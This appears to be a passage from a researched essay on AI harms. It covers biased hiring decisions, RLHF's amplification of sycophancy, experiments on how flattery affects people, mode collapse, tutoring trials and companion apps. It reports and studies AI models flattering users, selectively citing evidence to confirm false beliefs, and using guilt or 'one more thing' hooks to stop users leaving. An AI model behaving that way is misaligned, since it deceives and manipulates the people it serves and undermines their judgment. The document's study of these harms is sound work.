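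The text an employer gives the model also matters. Removing names from applications still leaves the dialect of the cover letter, which had a larger effect than names in Törnberg's tests. Asking for a ranking instead of separate scores may increase the effect of dialect, since Kondapally and colleagues found larger dialect gaps when models compared texts side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such increase for names, but they did find that candidates gained slightly from being listed first, which an employer can address by shuffling the order.

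### No fixed level of harm

Pretraining does not seem to fix the amount of prejudice in a model's decisions, since models trained on similar text can differ in which group they favour and by how much. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applications with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, a wider gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those gaps could be due to chance.

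This is thin evidence for a trend over time because it includes only one model from 2023, and a preference for Black names is also unequal treatment. But it does show that the size and direction of the bias can vary. Resnik's argument establishes that models pretrained on unfiltered human text have an inherent tendency to absorb its prejudices, because a model that left out the prejudiced patterns would predict that text less well. The harm to an applicant depends on how developers train the model afterwards and on what an employer lets it read and decide.

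## What optimizing for human preference does: flattery and sameness

An assistant's prejudices and its invented birthdays begin in pretraining. Flattery can also grow during preference optimization, because this stage makes a model produce more of whatever its judges reward, and judges may reward agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the common name for preference optimization that uses a reward model. The same arithmetic helps explain the complaint that assistants give everyone much the same answer.

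### When training amplifies agreement

In the exact solution given earlier, preference optimization multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Let *k* stand for 1/β, the strength of the optimization, so a weaker penalty means a larger *k*. Let *A* be 1 for an answer that endorses a false belief in the user's message and 0 for an answer that corrects it. The average of *A* is then the model's rate of sycophancy. After training, that rate is

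$$\text{rate}_{\text{after}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[A\,e^{kr}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{kr}\big]}$$

where both averages run over the answers the reference model would give. Subtracting the old rate, which is the plain average of *A*, gives the theorem:

$$\text{rate}_{\text{after}} - \text{rate}_{\text{before}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\;e^{kr}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{kr}\big]}$$

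The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and the denominator is always positive. So sycophancy rises exactly when agreement tends to go with high reward (strictly, with the exponential of reward) among the answers the reference model already gives.

Suppose a user thinks muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and the reference model endorses this false belief 30% of the time. Suppose also that endorsing it always earns 1 more unit of reward than correcting it. At strength 1, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 2.7, from 30:70 to about 82:70, so the trained model endorses the belief 54% of the time.

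| Extra reward for agreeing | Rate at strength 1 | Rate at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 54% | 76% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| −1 | 14% | 5% |

The same training raises sycophancy in the first row and lowers it in the last, and stronger optimization changes the rate more in both.

The shift is largest when the model is undecided. If the reference model endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, a gap of 1 at strength 1 would raise the rate to 2.7%, less than two points instead of 24. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune, but this holds only at moderate strengths. At strength 5, the 1% would become 60%.

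The theorem describes only the change from the reference model, so it does not explain the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues already found after supervised fine-tuning.

### Where the extra reward comes from

A reward model learns its scores from raters' choices, so a systematic gap between agreeing and correcting answers usually reflects those choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can reveal which kind raters prefer. If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, Shapira and colleagues proved, the average gap in reward is

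$$\text{gap} = \text{average of } \log\frac{P(\text{rater prefers the agreeing answer})}{P(\text{rater prefers the correction})}$$

over all such pairs. A gap of 1 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. Raters who chose the correction 73% of the time would produce the gap of −1 in the table. A slight taste can also matter if the optimization is strong. Raters who prefer agreement 51% of the time produce a gap of only 0.04, but at strength 10 this would raise a rate of 30% to 39%. If raters' choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, their bias still produces a gap in the same direction when it is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

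The average reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections can hide what training does to different kinds of agreement. In a hypothetical case, a fifth of the agreeing answers are gross flattery, which raters choose over a correction only 2% of the time. The rest are tactful, and raters choose them over a correction 70% of the time. Training at strength 1 raises agreement from 30% to about 44% of all answers, even though raters dislike gross flattery so intensely that agreeing answers earn slightly less reward than corrections on average. Gross flattery falls from 6% of all answers to 0.1%, while tactful agreement rises from 24% to 44%, so a developer who looked only for gross flattery would think the problem solved.

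Raters may prefer an answer that endorses a mistake because they find it kinder, even when they do not share the user's belief. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views when truthfulness and other qualities were equal. Raters may also share the misconception and choose the answer they think is right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is therefore strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. They did not test this conjecture, but it would apply to users' thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI added as a training signal in its April 2025 update.

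Collecting questions from both sides of every debate would not remove the bias, because the bias favours whatever the user has just asserted. Averaging over more raters would not help either if they all have the same taste. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that tired or distressed raters may start to reward different answers. Raters who share a stressful workplace may shift in the same direction, so averaging might not remove this bias either. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. They concede that most public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, and that far less is known about people who compare answers.

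### A penalty for agreeing

Developers could correct the raters' bias by hiring different raters, but they could also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\;\frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{kr}$ over the reference model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is its average over the corrections. In the example about muscle, λ is 1, which cancels the gap and keeps the rate at 30%. If corrections already receive enough reward, λ is zero and training is unchanged. Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all models no more sycophantic than the reference model, this penalty produces the one closest to the model ordinary training would have produced, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

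The guarantee is modest, because a model that endorsed the false belief 30% of the time before preference optimization will still do so afterwards. The penalty therefore doesn't reduce sycophancy that comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. A larger penalty could lower the rate, but it would move the model further from the original optimum.

The penalty also needs a detector that can tell which messages contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. If the detector couldn't identify false beliefs, the penalty would also apply when the model agrees with users who are right. Endorsement is difficult to detect because an answer can endorse a belief just by accepting the way the user framed the question. Any detector makes mistakes, and a model in training may learn to exploit them, for example by endorsing false beliefs in ways the detector misses.

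Calculating a separate λ for every question would also take too much computation, so a developer would probably use one value for all of them. Papadatos and Freedman had already shown that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward can reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their version, so we can't tell from their work how much of the usual benefit of preference optimization would remain.

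### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often agreement earns more reward in practice. They took trivia and other factual questions and added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." Other prompts challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers earned more on average. Three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters gave similar results, so using a larger model did not help within this range.

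They then used the reward model to pick the best of *N* answers from a model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning. This technique, called best-of-*N*, also shifts output towards higher rewards, and a larger *N* shifts it further. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had received higher rewards and fell on the others. A version of the same model that had been through preference optimization was more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned version.

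These results support the predicted direction, but the percentages may not carry over to commercial assistants, whose reward models are often much larger and use private data. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user, so they may have scored well for sounding warm or confident. One published sample prompt asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, so it contains no false belief to correct.

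The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches its exact optimum. Real training stops early and uses reward models that make errors, and these differences could strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect.

Even with these idealizations, the theorem separates the effect of the objective's mathematical form from that of the training signal, which critics often conflate. The objective amplifies whatever goes with high reward, and the training signal determines whether this is flattery or frankness. This fits the findings of Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, who compared training stages and found that preference optimization had uneven effects. Flattery would be inherent in preference-trained assistants only if no workable group of judges preferred corrections, but the reward models in these tests scored corrections higher on most prompts.

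Companies can also base feedback on explicit rules or other models instead of human judgments. Shapira and colleagues regard their analysis as support for this approach, since such feedback need not reproduce raters' preferences. But a judge model trained on human comparisons could favor agreement as raters do, so a developer would also have to measure how often it chooses answers that agree with the user over answers that correct the user.

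### How people respond to flattery

The best evidence that ordinary users like flattery, and that it affects them, comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science. The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and others, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, a broader standard than agreement with a false statement.

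On 3,027 general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action in 39% of cases. A figure in the article shows the models doing so 48 percentage points more often, which implies a rate of about 87%. The models also affirmed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

The most quoted comparison uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts in which the forum's verdict had gone against the writer, so the forum's rate of siding with the writer was 0% by design, though individual readers would surely have disagreed about some of the posts. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The finding held up against other baselines, including online crowdworkers' judgments. The article's headline figure, that models affirm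 users 49% more often than people do, seems to be an average of the three results in percentage points. All these rates describe an older generation of models, including GPT-4o.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then answered questions on a seven-point scale. The table shows how the ratings from people who got the flattering version differed from everyone else's.

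| Rating | Imagined quarrel, varied tone | Imagined quarrel, varied source | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologizing, taking the first step or changing one's behaviour. The effect in the live chat was a third as large as in the first experiment, but it came from one short conversation about an event the participants had lived through. Cheng and colleagues also examined messages participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of the participants who had received the critical version, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

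Flattery worked about as well in a neutral, machine-like tone as in a friendly one. It also worked equally well whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI, although they trusted the supposed AI less. A label such as "written by AI" therefore seems to offer weak protection. Flattery may have worked partly because flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

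Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated its quality 9% to 15% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it in the experiments on tone and live chat. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". If a company trained a model on such ratings, the ratings would create the positive reward gap in the theorem. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, but their experiments do not show it, because they measured people's ratings without training a model on them.

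The experiments also had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The 25-point difference in apologies could therefore have arisen because flattery discouraged apologies, because criticism encouraged them, or both. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. All participants were in the United States and took part in English. Still, the results show that an assistant's attitude can change what people intend to do after a single conversation.

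### Can flattery mislead a perfect reasoner?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sensible users can discount praise, using simulated users who never make a mistake in reasoning. These ideal Bayesians start with a probability for a claim and adjust it by exactly the right amount as evidence arrives.

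The simulated user begins undecided about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has the same steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing the true or the false answer according to her current probabilities.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
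4. The user updates her probabilities as if the chatbot were impartial.

Each report shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one answer or the other, so she becomes 99% sure of the false answer once reports for it outnumber reports for the truth by 12. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is about 0.8%. A chatbot that flatters in every round raises the chance to about 50%, because it keeps supporting whichever opinion she voices early on. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Even when the chatbot flattered in one round in ten, significantly more users ended up 99% sure of the falsehood than with an impartial one.

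They also tried a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled fewer users than the flattering chatbot at every level above zero, so invented evidence alone does not explain the result. The flattering chatbot misleads more users because their opinions affect what it reports next, and its reports then strengthen those opinions.

Banning falsehoods reduced the problem but didn't end it, because a truthful flatterer can still choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report. When the user voices the false belief, at least one piece supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so the flatterer can report supporting evidence that often. An impartial chatbot would do so 40% of the time. A developer who has solved hallucination may therefore still have a sycophantic assistant that misleads people.

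These users reason correctly but wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial, so "ideal" is too strong a word for them. In a stronger test, the user knows how the chatbot might flatter and estimates how often it does. She did much better. When flattery was heavy, she detected it easily and stopped learning anything from the chatbot. But when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, she still became convinced of the falsehood more often than with an impartial one. The truthful flatterer was more effective against this wary user than the one that lied, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of flattery.

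The effect on wary users was sometimes small, but small increases can affect many people when an assistant has hundreds of millions of users. However, the simulation contains no real people, and its simulated user has nobody else to ask. A friend or a newspaper could interrupt this feedback loop. The simulated user also needs at least 12 rounds to reach 99% certainty, so the length of the conversation matters as well as the tendency to flatter in each reply.

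Chandra and colleagues wanted to explain real cases in which people became sure of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but kept talking to it. The simulation shows that such suspicion may not be enough protection, though it cannot show what happened in his case.

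### Why answers become alike

The reweighting that amplifies agreement can also amplify other qualities raters like, including familiarity. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias and link to findings in cognitive psychology. They found this bias in existing preference data and concluded that it plays a central part in mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers when many others would be acceptable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), summarising their work, explains that a better reward model would not help because raters prefer text to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct, and a perfect model of their preferences would include this one.

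One can express the taste by adding a term to the reward. Suppose that an answer's reward is its quality *q* plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha k}\; e^{\,k\,q(x,y)}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. In an invented example, a reference model asked for a metaphor about time uses a river in 60% of its answers, a weaver in 30% and a glacier in 10%, and all three are equally good.

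| | Reference model | α*k* = 1 | α*k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60% | 78% | 97% |
| Weaver | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| Glacier | 10% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Chance that two such models give the same metaphor | 46% | 65% | 94% |

The last row shows how models from different companies could become alike without copying one another. If they learned from similar text, they start out giving similar answers the highest probability, and raters with the same taste push each model towards the same answer. Here too the training signal sets the direction, since raters who enjoyed surprises would have a negative α and spread the answers out. The form of the objective also contributes, because it scores answers one at a time and doesn't reward giving different people different answers. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves variety.

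Comparisons between training stages also suggest that optimizing for preference reduces variety. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and that direct preference optimization reduced it. After direct preference optimization, for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test, all of a model's answers to the same question had essentially the same meaning. But training on example answers can also narrow a model's range. Hamilton and Mimno traced an open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data its developers used after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can make a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

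### How similar different models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of sameness across models, *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. To measure similarity, they represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and compared the lists. A score near 1 means that two answers say almost the same thing. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

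These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for unrelated answers, which were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, but warned that this was only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so their answers still show some sameness, but less than the raw scores suggest.

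Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two visible groups of answers, rivers and weavers. In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% mentioned a river. A sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%) were more common than a weaver (13.6%), and there were many rarer choices, such as a glacier or a candle. In the original answers, which came from 43 models, 90.2% mentioned rivers and 3.3% mentioned weaving. These counts correct the earlier description but hardly weaken the impression of sameness. However, answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

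Neither study asked people for metaphors under the same conditions as the models. Perhaps most people would also choose a river, in which case the models would be repeating a human cliché. Jiang and colleagues could not say why different companies' models resemble one another, but they suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs. Typicality bias may be another cause. Nobody has yet separated these possible causes by varying one while holding the others fixed.

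A product can recover some of the lost variety without new training. *Verbalized Sampling* has the model write out several possible answers with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for many answers works about as well, or better. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised measured variety by changing the prompt. These remedies work because the model can still produce the rarer answers, but a company or user has to think to ask for them.

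### A harm that needs many users

Each person who asks an assistant for a metaphor may be pleased to get a river, but if many people get the same one, their writing becomes more alike. Doshi and Hauser found that help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories, which gave each writer a reason to use it, but also made the stories more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He similarly found that essays became less varied when people wrote them with InstructGPT.

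Advice can narrow in the same way. If one person asks an assistant what kind of restaurant to open, a popular, typical concept may be a good suggestion. It becomes worse advice if fifty people in the same county get it, because they will compete for the same customers. Preference optimization can cause the narrowing, but the harm also depends on how many people use the same model or similar ones, and on whether the products they use offer alternatives.

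There is still little evidence for this larger harm, that assistants will narrow what people think. Researchers have measured the similarity of answers, stories and essays, but the feared narrowing would happen over years. People may also edit what they receive, reject it or use it as a starting point for something of their own. Testing for this harm would require following what people write and decide over a long period, with some using varied assistants and others using uniform ones.

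## The same model in different products

One assistant may answer a request for a metaphor with a single suggestion, while another product built on the same model could offer ten. Studies that change the product but keep the model the same, or nearly the same, show how much these design choices matter. Most of them are about learning or companionship, where the feared harm is dependence, meaning that people rely on an assistant in a way that leaves them less able to manage without it.

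### One model, two tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In the autumn of 2023, the pupils practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second group also had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a prompt telling it to help with the current problem. The third group had the same model in the same chat window, but the prompt also included correct solutions and common mistakes that teachers had supplied, and it told GPT-4 to give hints without giving away the answer.

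In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar ones. All pupils in a class got the same treatment, but the school had assigned pupils to classes at random, so the groups were comparable. The scores below are out of 100 and are calculated from the estimates in an early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues.

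| What pupils had while practising | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| The same, plus the plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| The same, plus the hinting tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice but 17% worse on the exam, when they had to work alone. Pupils with the hinting tutor did far better than the textbook group in practice, and their exam results were statistically indistinguishable from that group's. Both chatbots used GPT-4, so the five-point gap between the two chatbot groups' exam scores came from differences between the products.

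The plain chatbot could have harmed pupils by teaching them mistakes or by doing the work for them. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues put that question to the chatbot ten times for each of 57 problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But its errors on a practice problem were only weakly related to pupils' performance on the matching exam problem. They concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch.

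The hinting tutor had the teachers' solutions and also withheld them from pupils, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each change contributed. A current model would rely less on the teachers' solutions, but it would also give pupils more correct answers to copy.

Pupils who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutor that gave hints overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A company that judged the two products by pupils' satisfaction would have missed the harm.

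By the earlier definitions, the lost exam marks are a contingent harm of chatbots that help pupils practise, because a workable version avoided them. But that version did not improve exam results. The exam also came straight after practice, so it is weak evidence of what pupils remembered months later.

### Larger tutoring trials

Two larger trials reported in 2026 found gains of very different sizes. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial with the bigger gain, which involved 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classes used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. They set the goals, had pupils work in pairs on a shared device and led a discussion afterwards. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely pupils' scores differ), enough to move a pupil from the middle to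 about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who were already stronger gained more. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found a much smaller gain in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Over two school years, pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for the platform without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

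In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the platform's founder, stresses a larger estimate from the same trial, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. That is a fair estimate of what a committed participant might gain, but a school deciding whether to offer the program needs the smaller figure. Both figures include the effect of the exercises, which may account for nearly all of the gain.

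These results don't show that Gemini is the better tutor, or that AI helps more when a teacher leads the lesson. The trials tested different products in different countries, and Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the one in Sierra Leone. The Tennessee trial took only pupils who were behind, while the Sierra Leone trial took whole classes. The comparison groups in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons, while many pupils in the Tennessee comparison group used other practice software. To find out whether the teacher made the difference, researchers would have to give similar classes the same tutor with and without a teacher leading the lesson.

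*Access is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to such a test. In two trials, American elementary pupils were given the same AI literacy platform to use either independently or with a person whose job was to keep them engaged. Nearly half of the pupils without a helper never used it, despite having time set aside for it. Oreopoulos and Low report that having a helper added between one and four minutes of use a week but did not raise achievement. Extra human attention therefore does not guarantee that a tutor will work, at least when pupils still use it so little.

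Varying the model is another way to separate the causes. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutors that differed in their model and reasoning setting, to human tutors, or to no tutoring. Each AI tutor used one prompt to plan lessons and another to teach live. On material for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that university students also learned more with AI. The trials covered 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and mathematics classes, whose instructors designed their own AI tools. The tools varied from class to class, so the average gain does not identify a design that others could copy. But the gain makes it hard to argue that AI tutors necessarily make university students learn less.

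### Voices and goodbyes

Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may come to depend on it differently from a pupil who copies its answers. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, summarizes a four-week trial that tested whether features of the product affect such dependence. Nearly 1,000 adults used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one, and the trial also varied whether their conversations were personal.

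The engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. These results do not fit the simple fear that a warmer voice and more intimate talk make people dependent.

The trial randomized voice and type of conversation, so it can support causal claims about them, but not about time spent, which participants largely chose. The voice modes were associated with better wellbeing when used briefly and worse wellbeing when used for long periods every day. Long use might have harmed people, but people who were already unhappy might also have talked for longer. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab therefore treat the link between long daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation.

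OpenAI separately analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional engagement was rare and concentrated in a small group of users. An average over all users could therefore hide serious harm to a few. Both studies also measured outcomes mostly through people's own reports of how they felt.

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, attract this kind of use. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app and counted replies that pressed the user to stay, for instance by using guilt or hinting at a secret.

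| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose. It shows that a companion app can let users leave without this kind of manipulation, but not why the other apps behaved differently. De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast supports their view that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour, but the comparison is correlational. The apps may have run on different models, and some featured characters that users had created, perhaps modelled on clingy lovers in fiction. Outsiders cannot tell from the replies whether a company employee asked for them.

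The same researchers then ran experiments that do support causal conclusions. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with one of six fixed lines, assigned at random, and participants could leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 people only read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The exchange ended with one of the same lines, except that the neutral version used a blander goodbye.

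| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| A promise of "one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| A complaint about an unanswered question | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

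Every manipulative line kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of promising one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other lines. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. One reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". Although the promise held people longest, it made them no more likely to want to quit the app.

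A minute and a half is a small loss, and participants had been paid to talk to Jessie. The experiments did not measure loneliness or lasting dependence, but they show that one line of text, without any change to the model, can make people act against an intention they have just stated. Another experiment found the promise equally effective after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not require a long relationship.

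Whether such effects count as harm depends on the comparison. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) propose two: a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. The pupils with the plain chatbot did worse on both comparisons, scoring lower than the textbook group and the users of the hinting tutor. Among companion apps, Flourish may be an example of more responsible design, but the audit did not measure how its users fare.

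Knox and colleagues also discuss a trait that seems closer to inherent: a digital companion never has to die or move away. Some Replika users have said they feel guilty at the thought of abandoning theirs. Designers still have choices about how the relationship ends. Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, distressed children when they died of neglect, but some later left home with a partner instead. Knox and colleagues offer this as one way to end a relationship gently, though they present most of their claims as hypotheses for others to test.

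The model itself can still be a source of harm. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. The models avoided the specified harmful behaviour, such as doing a pupil's task without teaching anything, in only 53.1% of evaluations. The evaluations, mostly done by another model, judged the replies and did not measure effects on people. The results suggest that a company that wants a harmless product has to counteract some of its model's tendencies.

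### The chat window itself

People use all the products compared so far by holding a conversation. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that this conversational format itself causes harm. Their best historical evidence is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. ELIZA had no training objective, yet its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was disturbed by how readily people felt it understood them.

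Ghosh and colleagues object that a chatbot usually gives a single answer. A search engine returns a list of sources that disagree, and a spreadsheet displays its formulas, so both encourage people to check and compare. A chatbot does this work out of sight and presents a fluent conclusion. It may then offer several next steps, which makes users feel in control but doesn't prompt them to question the answer. Ghosh and colleagues expect people who get used to this to lose both the skill and the will to weigh evidence for themselves.

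They also argue that conversation invites people to treat software as a companion. Someone can start with homework and end up confessing despair in the same window. Phrases such as "I understand" encourage this, although nobody at the other end has promised anything or can be held accountable as a therapist could.

Other harms on their list have less to do with conversation. They blame chatbots for faked nude images because typing a request is easier than editing a photograph, but they also mention websites that produce such images from an uploaded picture, without any conversation. Data centres use water and electricity because many people run large models, and a popular tool that ran such models through buttons would need them too. The sameness of chatbots' answers, which they partly attribute to shared training methods, would also persist under a new interface unless it displayed several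 answers.

The experiment in Turkey counts against the strongest version of their argument. Its harmless tutor used the same chat window as the harmful chatbot, so conversation alone did not cause the pupils' loss. The Tennessee trial gives their argument some unexpected support, because an empty text box can put people off as well as draw them in. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's leaders admitted that pupils often struggled to think of questions to ask a conversational tutor.

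Ghosh and colleagues would like to see more tools with sliders, simulations and structured forms, and more software that does one task inside a program people already use. They mention Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user has uploaded and cites them. A tool with sliders might show the man who wants to open a restaurant, without praising his courage, how changes in the rent or the number of diners would affect his savings and which assumption would use them up.

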